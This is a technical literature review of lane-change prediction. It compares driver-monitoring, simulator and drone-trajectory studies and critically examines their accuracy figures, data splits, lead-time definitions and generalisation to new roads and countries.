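In the best hidden Markov model in Brain4Cars, events outside the car influenced the driver's hidden state, which in turn produced the head movements. The model predicted lane changes with 83.8% precision and 79.2% recall, on average 3.8 seconds ahead. *Brain4Cars* (Jain, Koppula and colleagues, 2016) then replaced it with two LSTMs, one for inputs from inside the car and one for inputs from outside. This raised precision to 88.2% and recall to 86.0%, but shortened the average lead time to 3.4 seconds.

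Later papers tend to quote 90.5% precision and 87.4% recall at 3.5 seconds. These figures cover turns as well as lane changes and come from a version with better head tracking, although the results table gives that version an average lead time of 3.16 seconds. The lead time is an average over correct predictions only, each made as soon as the model was confident enough, so the figures do not mean that the model could predict 87% of manoeuvres at a fixed 3.5 seconds.

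It is also uncertain whether the lead time ends when the manoeuvre starts or when the car crosses the line. Jain and colleagues marked the start of each manoeuvre, before the car touched the line, but *Looking Inside Out* (2023), a later paper on the same videos, uses the moment of crossing. In the three-driver study, crossing came almost two seconds after the start, so this choice could account for more than half of a 3.5-second lead. *Looking Inside Out* also reports that only 634 of the 700 clips are still public, including 247 lane changes, and that each clip runs from six seconds to one second before the manoeuvre.

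False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using such a model. With 274 lane changes, the LSTM's precision and recall imply about 236 correct predictions and 32 wrong ones. Nearly all the wrong ones must have come from the 295 examples of straight driving, since the reported false positive rate for lane changes was 10.8%. At that rate, the model would wrongly predict a lane change almost 80 times in an hour of lane keeping, which contains 720 five-second stretches. With a higher confidence threshold, the model would raise fewer false alarms but miss more lane changes.

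Other groups have used the Brain4Cars clips to compare networks. *Driver Intention Anticipation Based on In-Cabin and Driving Scene Monitoring* (2020) cut the clips off five, four, three, two and one seconds before the manoeuvre to test how early a prediction was possible. *Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists scores from several papers on all five manoeuvres. Networks that used only the in-cabin video were right about 77% to 84% of the time, while the best network that also used the outside inputs had an F1 score of about 92%. The networks also differed in design, so the outside inputs may not explain the whole gap.

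The three-driver study tested every model at fixed times before the manoeuvre began, which makes its results easier to interpret. The table gives average accuracy over five rounds, with a different fifth of the data held back for testing in each.

| Model | 0.5 s before | 2 s before | 3.5 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three bidirectional LSTMs | 96.1% | 94.5% | 89.5% |
| One bidirectional LSTM | 93.8% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
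| Feed-forward network | 93.4% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| Random forest | 93.1% | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| One-directional LSTM | 92.5% | 91.1% | 85.6% |
| Support vector machine | 91.5% | 91.8% | 83.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 91.3% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Hidden Markov model | 81.6% | 75.0% | 69.4% |

The most informative baseline, the feed-forward network, had no memory and received only the mean, spread, maximum and minimum of each signal over six seconds. It still came within three points of the ensemble at every horizon, and it did slightly better than the recurrent networks when predicting more than four seconds ahead. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from recording the driver's head and eyes for six seconds rather than from the type of network.

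Zhao and colleagues found a steeper decline. Their F1 score was 0.87 on the last second before the car began to drift sideways and 0.70 on the last five seconds, but these scores come from differently trained models. The first model was trained to label only the final second as preparation for a lane change, and it scored 0.66 over five seconds. The second was trained on the final two seconds.

Both models also had lower recall at the far end of the window than their five-second averages. The first model's recall was 80% over the last three seconds and 61% over the last five. If the test moments were evenly spread, its recall between three and five seconds ahead was about a third. The same calculation gives about half for the second model.

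A longer input would probably help. When Zhao and colleagues extended it from 1 second to 1.5, accuracy rose by four to six points, depending on how they labelled the data. They were wary of going further because a longer input needs a larger network and older frames may contain irrelevant behaviour. The three-driver study used six seconds of input, which may partly explain its higher scores, though it also reduced the video to 18 numbers per frame and learned from far fewer drivers.

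### What these samples can support

The 201 sequences in the three-driver study were not independent, because each driver supplied dozens of them and people have habits. With 201 independent sequences, an accuracy of 96.1% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 98%. The true uncertainty is larger, even for the same three drivers on similar roads.

Three people also provide little evidence about drivers in general. Even if the model worked well for all three and they were a random sample of the population, it could still fail for as many as 63% of drivers, at 95% confidence. With ten drivers and no failures, the limit would be 26%, and with 83, about 4%. These limits apply only if researchers test the model on each driver after training it on other people.

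In the results given here, none of the three studies tested its model on drivers left out of training. Jain and colleagues held out manoeuvres for testing, but not drivers. Zhao and colleagues randomly put 70% of events in the training set and 30% in the validation set. Their drivers contributed about ten events each, counting lane keeping. For a driver with ten events, the chance that all of them ended up in the same set is below 3%, so the training set almost certainly included nearly every driver in the validation set. They describe no separate test set, so if they used the validation results to choose settings, the scores will be somewhat too high.

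*Lane Change Prediction* (Bullinger-Hoffmann, Beggiato and colleagues, 2017) describes an on-road study with 60 participants, so larger samples are feasible even when researchers have to recruit people and equip a car.

The three-driver study also tested whether the ensemble was more accurate than a single bidirectional LSTM. The researchers split the data at random 20 times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing, and compared the two sets of 20 accuracies with a t-test. The ensemble's advantage was statistically significant at 0.5 seconds (p = 0.010) and 2 seconds (p = 0.008), but not at 3.5 seconds (p = 0.111).

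That test treats the 20 splits as independent experiments, although they all reuse the same 201 sequences and any two training sets share most of their examples. More splits would lower the p-value without adding any new lane changes. A common correction for this overlap would multiply the standard error by about 2.4. The advantage would then not be significant at any of the three horizons, though the ensemble may still be better.

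### Head pose or gaze

Head pose is the direction of the face, and gaze is the direction of the eyes. The two differ when a driver checks a mirror without turning the head. Researchers disagree about whether measuring gaze as well as head pose makes lane-change predictions much more accurate.

In *On the Roles of Eye Gaze and Head Dynamics*, Doshi and Trivedi (2009) note that gaze may be a better guide to a driver's attention, but head motion is easier to measure. Trivedi and Doshi (2008) had earlier trained a classifier on different combinations of cues from real driving. Head motion, lane position and the vehicle's movement together predicted lane changes reliably, and adding gaze helped less than adding head pose.

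Jain and colleagues left gaze out of their model because no method could yet estimate it reliably in a moving car in daylight. The model wrongly predicted some lane changes in which drivers relied on their memory of the traffic and moved only their eyes. *Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Jain's Brain4Cars team named eye tracking as a possible improvement.

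The quality of the measurement can matter as much as the choice of cue. When Jain and colleagues switched to software that tracked 68 points on the face and estimated the head's position in three dimensions, precision across all manoeuvres rose from 84.5% to 90.5% and recall from 77.1% to 87.4% on the same recordings. The small benefit from gaze in 2008 may likewise partly reflect the limits of the eye trackers of the time.

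Later studies have not settled the question, because few of them isolate gaze. The three-driver study used both gaze and head pose, but its test without driver signals removed both at once. *Dynamics of Driver's Gaze* (2018) used gaze alone, measuring how long and how often drivers looked at each area during freeway driving. The patterns differed between lane changes and lane keeping, but they predicted a manoeuvre at most a few hundred milliseconds ahead. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* reported gains of up to 6.5 points across many manoeuvres, but these were for using gaze compared with no gaze, not for adding gaze to head pose.

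Much of the newest work is about measuring gaze accurately. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) notes that few public datasets of driver recordings include a true measurement of gaze direction to check estimates against. It presents one recorded with an eye tracker, along with a model that uses the scene outside as well as the driver's face. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* notes that even with a good estimate of the eye's direction, small calibration errors can place the gaze on the wrong object.

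The evidence so far favours measuring head pose first and possibly adding gaze. Gaze is likely to help most with drivers who barely move their heads. A study of three or ten people may include no such drivers, and averaging over a larger group would hide the benefit to them.

Fewer researchers seem to be doing driver-monitoring studies than before. Those reviewed in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, from July 2026, date from 2009 to 2020, and most of the later work it describes predicts the behavior of target vehicles. Geng and colleagues avoid driver data partly because such data are sensitive and, in their view, can therefore be collected only in simulators. The road studies above show that the data can also be collected in real cars, although drivers may well object to being filmed all the time.

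### Driving simulators

Simulators can produce far more lane changes than the 957 that these three road studies recorded in total. Geng and colleagues describe an experiment in which 51 people made 3,111 lane changes on a simulated highway, about 61 each.

The participants did a secondary task while driving, and they stopped doing it about seven seconds before crossing the lane line. The researchers took this as the first stage of planning. The participants then began to move towards the next lane, turning the steering wheel by 2.5 degrees on average. This timing agrees fairly well with the three-driver road study, in which the first mirror check came about eight seconds before the crossing. The two studies timed different behaviours, but both suggest that drivers start preparing well before the car moves sideways.

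The researchers considered the steering angle the most promising early predictor. It is easy to measure because it doesn't require analyzing video of the driver's face. But it changes only once the driver has begun to act, so it can't give the several seconds of warning that a mirror check might.

A simulator lets researchers control the traffic. They can show every participant the same slow truck and the same gap in the next lane, then change one thing, such as the speed of the car behind. On the road, traffic varies, so a driver may look in the mirror more often simply because traffic is heavier. Simulators also record the position of every vehicle without error.

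Simulators also let researchers study more near-collisions than anyone could safely stage on a public road. Hu and colleagues, whose work Geng and colleagues summarise, examined how drivers avoid rear-end collisions when vehicles merge on a three-lane highway. They collected 1,326 valid trials from 24 people and gave each person a personality questionnaire. A decision tree predicted the drivers' manoeuvres with 79.2% accuracy on the training data and 80.3% on the test data.

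The same design makes the behaviour less natural. Participants did about 55 trials each, so they would soon have learned to expect a merging vehicle, whereas a surprised driver may react more slowly or not look at all. People in a simulator also know they can't be hurt, so they may accept smaller gaps or check less carefully than they would on the road. A model that predicts their behaviour accurately could therefore be wrong about drivers on real roads.

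Face tracking is also easier indoors, where steady lighting would hide some problems that occur on the road. In Brain4Cars, the face tracker failed in 6% of manoeuvres because the light changed, for example when the car passed under trees. Trivedi (2011) built a system that detected drivers' intentions in real time on the road, and described the difficulties of moving such predictions out of the laboratory.

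Simulators can't give a realistic false-alarm rate, because the experimenter decides how often drivers have a reason to change lanes. They are better suited to finding out which of a driver's cues change in response to traffic, and in what order. Researchers would then need to check whether the same cues appear on the road, ideally with the same drivers.

### Distracted drivers and lane changes that never happen

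Jain and colleagues found that distraction was the main cause of false positives, because the model sometimes misclassified talking to a passenger or looking at the scenery as checking the traffic. They left the problem to other research. The accuracy reported in the three-driver study applies to attentive drivers, since the study assumed that participants were concentrating on the road and limited drives to about an hour to avoid overloading them.

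Sun and Song tried to measure inattention directly. Besides the gaze zone, they gave their model a number that rises steadily from the moment the driver stops looking at the road ahead. Adding this number made the results worse. A likely reason is that the number is the same after two seconds of checking a mirror as after two seconds of looking at a phone, although the first suggests a planned lane change and the second an accidental one.

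The three-driver study included only lane changes that were intended and completed, so it has no accidental ones. A driver who drifts out of the lane while reading a message has not checked the mirror, so a model that has learned to associate lane changes with mirror checks will probably predict lane keeping until the car is already moving sideways.

The same is true of drivers who mean to change lanes but don't look. In NHTSA's study of crashes and near-crashes around Washington, fewer than half of the drivers looked towards the left mirror in the three seconds before a planned change to the left. A warning would be most useful to the drivers who had not looked, but their behaviour gives a driver-watching model the fewest signs of what they intend. A model's average accuracy on ordinary lane changes is a poor guide to its accuracy in these cases.

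A system could use a missing glance as a clue. If the car is moving towards the line and the driver has not checked the mirror, the movement is either accidental or careless, and both may call for a warning. McCall and colleagues had a similar idea when they used head motion to separate intended lane changes from drift. To test this idea properly, researchers would need recordings of real drifts and unchecked lane changes, which are rare in a few hours of driving by people who know they are being filmed.

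Abandoned lane changes cause the opposite error, a false alarm, because the labels count them as lane keeping. Jain and colleagues recognised that when a driver scans the traffic, the model can either predict a lane change at once or wait for more information, and its score depends on which it does.

Lu, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Sensing Shapes Real-World Decision-Making through Dynamic Evidence Accumulation*, used more than 370 minutes of real driving with eye tracking. They deliberately included "latent" lane changes, in which drivers seemed to be considering a move whether or not they made it. Their model keeps a running total that starts at zero. The vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane push the total up or down, and the one the driver is looking at counts for more. In the model, the driver changes lanes if the total reaches an upper limit and stays if it reaches a lower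 one.

Drivers changed lanes more often when the traffic favoured it. When the situation was clearer, they decided faster and looked back and forth between vehicles less often. The model reproduced the share of lane changes slightly better than an existing model of attention and choice, with a mean squared error of 0.021 compared with 0.024.

These results describe how drivers decide, but the researchers did not test whether lane changes can be predicted seconds ahead. They also relied on signs such as eye movements to identify when a driver was considering a change, then used eye movements again to explain the decision. A driver who thought about changing lanes without looking around would not appear in the data. To find those cases, researchers would have to ask drivers what they had intended, for instance while replaying the recording soon after the trip.

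## Studies of traffic filmed from above

A drone hovering over a highway can film every vehicle on a stretch of road, and software turns the video into a track of each vehicle's position. The tracks don't include drivers' head or eye movements, so researchers use them to predict a target vehicle's lane changes from its motion and surroundings alone. Drone recordings cover far more drivers than cabin cameras do. One set covers about 110,000 vehicles, while the largest of the three main cabin-camera studies had 83 drivers.

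### NGSIM, highD and exiD

Most of this research uses three data sets. In 2005 the US Federal Highway Administration's Next Generation Simulation project (NGSIM) filmed two California freeways, I-80 and US-101, from the tops of tall buildings. A team at RWTH Aachen University in Germany later flew drones over straight stretches of highway to make highD, and exiD uses the same method at entries and exits. *Multi-scenario highway lane-change intention prediction* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the two German sets.

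| | NGSIM | highD | exiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 2 freeway sections | 6 straight sections | 7 entries and exits |
| Length of each | about 500 m and 640 m | about 420 m | about 420 m |
| Video | 1.5 hours | 16.5 hours | 16 hours |
| Vehicles | about 11,800 | about 110,500 | about 69,200 |
| Frames per second | 10 | 25 | 25 |

Position errors in highD are usually below 10 cm. Speeds are less certain because software computes them from differences between positions, which magnifies the position errors. If two NGSIM positions a tenth of a second apart were each wrong by 10 cm in opposite directions, the computed speed would be wrong by 2 m/s, which is faster than most cars move sideways in a lane change. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* therefore smooths the positions before computing speeds and accelerations.

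Errors in distances and speeds can noticeably affect predictions. In *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, a model tested on data from I-80 was right 90.1% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 86.5% when random errors, typically 10 cm in distances and 0.1 m/s in speeds, were added to its inputs, and to 68.0% when the errors were five times as large.

The short stretch of road in view is a bigger limitation. A car travelling at 30 m/s crosses a 420 m section in 14 seconds. A model that observes for three seconds and predicts up to six seconds ahead needs nine seconds of data before the lane change. De Cristofaro and colleagues could use 9,517 lane changes from highD when observing for one second and predicting up to three seconds ahead, but only 3,835 when observing for three seconds and predicting up to six. If a driver changes lanes just after leaving the picture, the data can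 show only lane keeping.

None of the three data sets records turn signals, and drones fly mostly in daylight and good weather. The view from above has no blind spots, whereas a truck can hide a car from an automated vehicle's sensors. Models tested on these tracks therefore have better information about the surrounding traffic than they would have in a vehicle on the road.

### Newer networks against older ones

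Yuan, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023), in *Lane Change Intention Recognition and Vehicle Status Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a temporal convolutional network as an alternative to the LSTM. The convolutional network's filters use only current and past frames, and the gaps between those frames widen with each layer, so a few layers can cover a long window. The researchers used an hour of drone video of a freeway in Asia, from the CitySim data set, and gave the model five seconds of motion for the target vehicle and up to six neighbours.

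The network was right 96.1% of the time, compared with 95.3% for an LSTM and 94.2% for a support vector machine, an older method that fits a boundary between classes. Adding an attention layer raised the network's accuracy to 98.2%.

The model would probably score lower on vehicles it has never seen. The researchers cut 37,570 lane-change sequences from the tracks of 545 vehicles, about 69 from each, and describe splitting them randomly into training and test data. They do not mention keeping each vehicle's sequences together, so a test sequence may differ from a training sequence by only a few frames. They also computed the speed at each frame from positions up to eight frames later, so the model's input included information from about a quarter of a second into the future.

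De Cristofaro and colleagues compared an LSTM, a convolutional network and a Transformer on highD. They counted a lane change from the moment the vehicle's centre crossed the line, and ended each example at a random time up to three, four, five or six seconds before that. They randomly assigned 60% of the examples to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. The table shows the accuracy of each network's best overall version with one second of observation.

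| Lane change within | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 94.1% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| 4 s | 89.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| 5 s | 83.8% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| 6 s | 81.4% | 82.5% | 85.2% |

The convolutional network achieved the highest accuracy in the study, 97.5%, but the Transformer did better in most of the other settings. Observing for two or three seconds instead of one did not consistently improve the results. The LSTM, with its very narrow layers, was a weak baseline.

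*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for a newer design. Its model takes three seconds of motion for up to six neighbouring vehicles and predicts the manoeuvre and path of all of them at once. It represents the vehicles as points in a network, linked by their gaps and relative speeds, and uses attention to weight the neighbours by their relevance to each vehicle. The researchers kept overlapping examples of the same vehicles on the same side of the data split. The macro-F1 scores on highD (the average of the F1 scores for the three manoeuvres) are as follows.

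| Time before the lane change | Scene model | Earlier Transformer | LSTM | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.918 | 0.878 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| 2 s | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 1 s | 0.957 | 0.937 | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| Just before | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.897 | 0.913 |

The support vector machine did at least as well as the LSTM at every horizon. The earlier Transformer, from 2023, classified manoeuvres well but predicted paths badly. Its typical position error four seconds ahead was 4.89 m, compared with 4.67 m for assuming that each vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. The scene model's error was 1.33 m. Researchers who propose a model also set up the models they compare it with. Here they rebuilt some of those from published descriptions, so a poor result for one of them may partly reflect the rebuilding.

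Much of the scene model's advantage came from information about other vehicles. On the two NGSIM roads, a version that used only the target vehicle's motion had an average F1 of 0.618. The score rose to 0.677 when neighbouring vehicles were included as plain inputs, to 0.746 when they were linked in a network, and to 0.802 when gaps and relative speeds were added. The remaining components brought it to 0.905.

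Predicting several vehicles together also makes it possible to check whether their predicted paths are compatible, which single-vehicle studies cannot do. In 8.7% of the I-80 scenes, the model predicted that two vehicles would come within 2 m of each other at some point in the next four seconds. The best competing model did so in 10.9%. Since 2 m is less than the width of a lane, a planner would have to treat many of those predictions as collisions.

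### Decision trees against recurrent networks

Shi, Lin and colleagues found that boosted decision trees predicted lane changes better than an LSTM. They built the trees with LightGBM, a widely used program for gradient boosting, and gave the LSTM two layers of 256 and 128 units. Both models received about 100 features, including speeds, position in the lane, gaps to neighbouring vehicles and time to collision. The researchers trained the models on four sites in each German data set and tested them on the remaining sites, two in highD and three in exiD.

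A successor paper, *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), combined the two approaches. A bidirectional LSTM summarised the tracks, and LightGBM made the prediction from that summary and a larger set of features. The table gives macro-F1 for all three models, with the hybrid's scores taken from the paper's abstract.

| Data and horizon | LSTM | LightGBM | Hybrid |
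|---|---|---|---|
| highD, 1 s | 0.916 | 0.936 | 0.956 |
| highD, 2 s | 0.885 | 0.913 | 0.912 |
| highD, 3 s | 0.843 | 0.876 | 0.835 |
| exiD, 1 s | 0.770 | 0.900 | 0.925 |
| exiD, 2 s | 0.723 | 0.834 | 0.820 |
| exiD, 3 s | 0.688 | 0.782 | 0.761 |

LightGBM beat the LSTM by two to three points on straight road and by 9 to 13 points near ramps, probably because many of the carefully designed features already summarised the past second, such as the average and spread of the vehicle's speed, so the trees did not need a memory. On straight road, the trees did best with just one second of history. The LSTM was trained on only four sites, and Shi, Lin and colleagues acknowledge keeping it small for speed. A larger network trained on more roads might do better.

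Engineered features can help newer networks too. In *KnowLCP*, Lu, Xu and colleagues fed measures of collision risk into the attention layers of a Transformer that also received the raw tracks. On NGSIM and highD, their full model improved intention prediction by an average of 8.3% to 10.3% over the best earlier models.

The evidence for the hybrid is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Shi, Wang and colleagues write that it beat LightGBM at every horizon, and the LightGBM scores in their introduction support this, such as 0.782 on highD at three seconds. But their results table lists that score as 0.876, the same as in the earlier study, and by that table the hybrid is clearly ahead only at one second. The table meant to show the hybrid's results repeats the bidirectional LSTM's numbers row for row, and those numbers match the ordinary LSTM's in the earlier study. Until the researchers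 correct the tables, the hybrid's improvement remains uncertain even at one second.

Both studies also tried several lengths of history and appear to have chosen the one that scored best on the test sites, which would make all the scores slightly too high.

### Straight road and ramps

Every model in the table above did worse on exiD than on highD. *From Observation to Prediction* (Abouras and Elias, 2026) reports a similar gap for a two-layer LSTM. The model's inputs were the target vehicle's position, speed and acceleration and the differences from eight neighbours, over only five frames, or a fifth of a second. With equal numbers of left changes, right changes and lane keeping, accuracy on straight road was 97.8% at one second and 94.6% at four, compared with 82.8% and 76.9% near ramps.

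The direction of a lane change was also harder to predict near ramps. In a two-stage version, a second network only classified changes as left or right. Its accuracy on straight road was above 99% at every prediction horizon, but near ramps it fell from 96.7% at one second to 82.2% at four.

Drivers near ramps have different goals. A driver on an entry lane has to merge before the lane ends, so the lane change is almost certain, but its timing depends on gaps in traffic. A driver already on the highway may move left to make room or may slow down instead. Another may cut across towards an exit, but the tracks don't show that intention until the vehicle starts to change lanes.

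A model can also learn where lane changes happen at a particular site. In Abouras and Elias's model, the most influential input for all three manoeuvres was the vehicle's *x* coordinate, which helps locate it within the site. They split the data 80:20 and don't describe separating it by site, so their scores may partly reflect knowledge of individual ramps that wouldn't help elsewhere. The LightGBM study avoids this problem within Germany by splitting its data by site.

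The gap in performance between straight road and ramps is probably larger than the difference in macro-F1 scores. At one second, Shi, Lin and colleagues had about 250 examples of lane keeping for each left change on highD, but only about eight on exiD. Their accuracy figures are consistent with test sets in roughly these proportions. Suppose the highD model had 90% precision and 90% recall for left changes, in line with its F1 of 0.90. With the same error rates but only eight lane-keeping examples per left change, its precision would exceed 99% and its F1 would be about 0.95. The actual F1 for left changes on exiD was 0.85, so at equal proportions the gap would be about ten points instead of about five.

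### Longer horizons and cars that are already drifting

Scores generally fall as the horizon grows, whichever network researchers use. With two seconds of observation, De Cristofaro and colleagues' Transformer identified 96.1% of lane changes up to three seconds ahead and 82.6% up to six seconds ahead. The examples were spread evenly over each interval, so if the six-second model matched the three-second model on changes within three seconds, it identified only about 69% of those three to six seconds ahead. The six-second model also misread 14.8% of lane-keeping examples as lane changes, compared with 2.7% for the three-second model.

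The Transformer began to miss lane changes two to three seconds before the crossing, and training it on longer horizons did not move that point. A simple calculation suggests why. Abouras and Elias timed 40 lane changes by experienced drivers on empty highways and got durations of two to six seconds. Take a smooth five-second change between lanes 3.75 m wide, in which the car's distance from the centre of its old lane after *t* seconds is:

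y = (3.75 / 2) × [1 − cos(πt / 5)]

The car's centre crosses the line after 2.5 seconds.

| Time before crossing | Distance from lane centre | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0 m | 0 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.09 m | 0.36 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.77 m | 0.95 m/s |

One second before the crossing, the car is well outside the ordinary drift of about 0.4 m that Jokhio and colleagues measured, and it is moving sideways at more than six times the speed they used to mark the start of a lane change. A rule that flagged any car drifting that fast would detect it without a learned model, so in this example a model's entire score at one second could come from movement that has already begun. Two seconds before the crossing, the car is still close to the lane centre, and only its sideways speed indicates a lane change. Three seconds before, a model has to rely on the surrounding traffic and the car's speed along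 the road.

Measuring the horizon from the start of the manoeuvre reduces this effect but does not remove it. Shi, Lin and colleagues use the 0.2 m rule to define the start. The car in the example meets this rule about 0.74 seconds after it begins to move sideways. For just over half of the last second before this "start", it is already moving sideways faster than 0.15 m/s, the threshold used by Jokhio and colleagues.

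The models' mistakes also suggest that they rely on drift. The scene model sometimes predicted a lane change for a car that drifted slightly and then stayed in its lane. Abouras and Elias saw the same in their LSTM and took it as a sign that the model had detected subtle motion. Researchers could measure how much of a score depends on drift by reporting results separately for cars whose sideways speed is still below 0.15 m/s at the moment of prediction, but none of these studies does so.

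Detecting a drift early is still useful to an automated vehicle that has to brake for a cut-in, but only if the computing time is short. Abouras and Elias's model took about one second to produce a prediction, and they acknowledge that its predictions for one second ahead would therefore arrive too late to help.

Lane changes to the right may be harder to predict far ahead than changes to the left. De Cristofaro and colleagues' Transformer, using two seconds of observation to predict up to six seconds ahead, had an F1 of 0.86 for left changes and 0.80 for right ones. In Germany, drivers mostly move left to overtake, and the tracks show them catching up with a slower vehicle first. A return to the right often has no such visible trigger. However, the LightGBM model did slightly better on right changes than on left ones, so the difference may depend on the features or the labels.

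### Why two headline figures may not be comparable

Yuan and colleagues report 98.2% accuracy in predicting lane changes up to about three seconds ahead. On highD, at three seconds, the LightGBM model of Shi, Lin and colleagues had a macro-F1 of 0.876 and an accuracy of 99.1%. Accuracy and macro-F1 are not directly comparable. The highD test had about 80 lane-keeping examples for each left change and each right change, so always predicting lane keeping would score 97.6% accuracy.

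The studies also differ in what they mean by three seconds, how they separate the test data and how much lane keeping they include.

| Study | Meaning of "three seconds" | Test data | Lane-keeping examples per lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Up to 3 s before the front of the vehicle touches the line | Random split | 0.5 |
| De Cristofaro and colleagues | Up to 3 s before the centre crosses the line | Random split | 1 |
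| Shi, Lin and colleagues | A lane change within 3 s | Separate sites | about 40 on highD, 1 on exiD |
| *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* | 3 s before the recorded lane number changes | Separate tracks from the same roads | 0.6 on highD, counting one vehicle per scene |

The choice of end point alone changes how early a prediction appears to be. In the five-second lane change above, a car 1.8 m wide touches the line about 0.8 seconds before its centre crosses it, so a prediction made three seconds before the touch comes about 3.8 seconds before the crossing. Lu, Xu and colleagues use another convention, assuming that the driver's intention begins two seconds before the lane change.

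The scene model had to predict lane changes exactly three seconds ahead, which is harder than predicting them at any point in a three-second window. But its lane-keeping examples came from stretches at least five seconds away from any lane change, so they left out many of the ambiguous moments that a system on the road would have to classify.

Two studies of the same recordings can have very different ratios of lane keeping to lane changes. At one second on exiD, Abouras and Elias counted about 27 lane-keeping examples per lane change before they balanced the classes, while Shi, Lin and colleagues had about four.

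These proportions have a large effect on false alarms. Yuan and colleagues report precision above 99.6% for lane changes in both directions, on data with twice as many lane-change sequences as lane-keeping ones. Their model misclassified about 0.6% of the lane-keeping sequences as lane changes. At highD's ratio of 40 lane-keeping examples per lane change, the same error rates would give a precision of about 81%, so roughly one in five predicted lane changes would be a false alarm.

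## Tests on new drivers, new roads and continuous driving

A lane-change model can do worse on the road than in testing for three common reasons. The test may reuse drivers or places from the training data, traffic on the road may differ from that in the recordings, and the test may contain far more lane changes than ordinary driving does.

### What training and test data share

The meaning of a good test score depends on how researchers divide their recordings into training and test data. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) kept each recording entirely in one set, so nearly identical frames cannot appear in both, but the same stretch of road can.

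| Unit kept together | What both sides can still share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short sequence | The same lane change, a few frames apart | Yuan and colleagues |
| Whole event | Drivers and places | Zhao and colleagues |
| Vehicle track | Places and the surrounding traffic | Kılınç and colleagues |
| Recording | Places | Manzour and colleagues |
| Site | Country and recording method | Shi, Wang and colleagues |

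A driver-disjoint test, in which no driver appears in both the training and test data, matters most for cabin cameras, because they record the same person many times. None of the three main studies that monitored drivers reported such a test. In drone recordings, most vehicles pass the camera only once, so keeping each vehicle's track entirely in either the training or the test data separates the drivers nearly as well. A model trained on these recordings can still learn driving patterns specific to one location.

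Comparing scores from different studies does not measure the size of that effect, because the tests also differ in how much lane keeping they contain. It is fairer to test the same model on familiar and unfamiliar roads. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, using models that predict the path of a car moving out of a lane blocked by a crash. They trained the models on data from a merging section in Nanjing, China, and tested them without retraining at another site in Nanjing and one in Chongqing. The table gives the average position error over the next five seconds.

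| Test data | New model | Older LSTM model |
|---|---|---|
| Other lane changes at the training site | 0.71 m | 0.80 m |
| New site, same city | 0.76 m | 0.92 m |
| New site, another city | 0.78 m | 0.97 m |

In the other city, the error rose by 10% for the new model and 21% for the older one. The test at the training site therefore overstated both models' accuracy and understated the difference between them. Even the results in the first row may depend partly on conditions shared by the training and test sets. The 1,374 lane changes at the training site followed only 50 crashes, about 27 each, and the researchers split the lane changes at random, so most crashes probably supplied examples to both sets.

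### The same network in Germany and Hong Kong

In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations* (2025), De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues trained a Transformer on drone recordings from Germany and Hong Kong. The German recordings came from the exiD dataset, and the Hong Kong recordings covered 13.8 hours and about 99,800 vehicles at five sites. The network used one second of positions and distances to predict whether a vehicle would change lanes within the next four seconds. The researchers mirrored the Hong Kong data because traffic there drives on the left, and they left out ramps and sharper bends.

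| Training data | Accuracy in Germany | Accuracy in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.44% | 71.94% |
| Hong Kong | 81.96% | 75.63% |
| Both | 86.29% | 75.95% |

The paper's abstract reports scores of 85.44% with dataset-specific training and 71.94% across datasets, a drop of 13.5 points. However, the first score was measured in Germany and the second in Hong Kong, where even a network trained on local data reached only 75.63%. About ten of the 13.5 points therefore arise because the network predicts Hong Kong traffic less well, wherever it is trained. Training in the other place lowered the score by 3.7 points in Hong Kong and 3.5 in Germany.

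The abstract also gives accuracy of up to 86.84% for training on both datasets, but in the results tables that figure is for a network trained and tested only on German vehicles within a limited speed range. The network trained on both datasets reached 86.29% in Germany.

Even the smaller losses are uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 948 examples, so each loss is about 35 examples, close to the margin of error. De Cristofaro and colleagues also don't say whether they kept sites separate when they split each dataset 80:20 into training and test sets. The locally trained network was probably tested on the same roads it was trained on, so some of its advantage may reflect features of those roads rather than of the drivers.

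The researchers first suspected speed, because the German vehicles were faster on average. They retrained the networks using only vehicles travelling at 20 to 30 m/s. The locally trained networks still did better, so the researchers concluded that something else must differ. Their results support this conclusion only for Germany, where the advantage of local training grew to 7.4 points. In Hong Kong it shrank to 0.8 points, about three examples out of 380, so speed may explain much of the loss there.

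They do not determine whether driving style or the road situations differ. They also suggest that lane changes in Hong Kong may be harder to predict, or that the network suits German traffic because they tuned its design on highD.

The most useful result for a manufacturer is that models trained on data from both places did at least as well in each place as models trained only on local data. The manufacturer would then not need to switch between regional models. The combined training set was presumably twice as large, though, so the small gains over local training may come from more data rather than more varied data.

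### Lane changes near a crash

Traffic can also change on a single road. Chen and colleagues flew drones over the Nanjing merging section on weekday mornings for a year and compared lane changes around crashed vehicles with ordinary lane changes. They divided the ordinary changes into discretionary ones, which drivers make to get a better position, and mandatory ones, which here meant moving out of a merging lane.

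| | Around a crash | Discretionary | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one follower did not yield | 79.4% | 21.7% | 28.6% |
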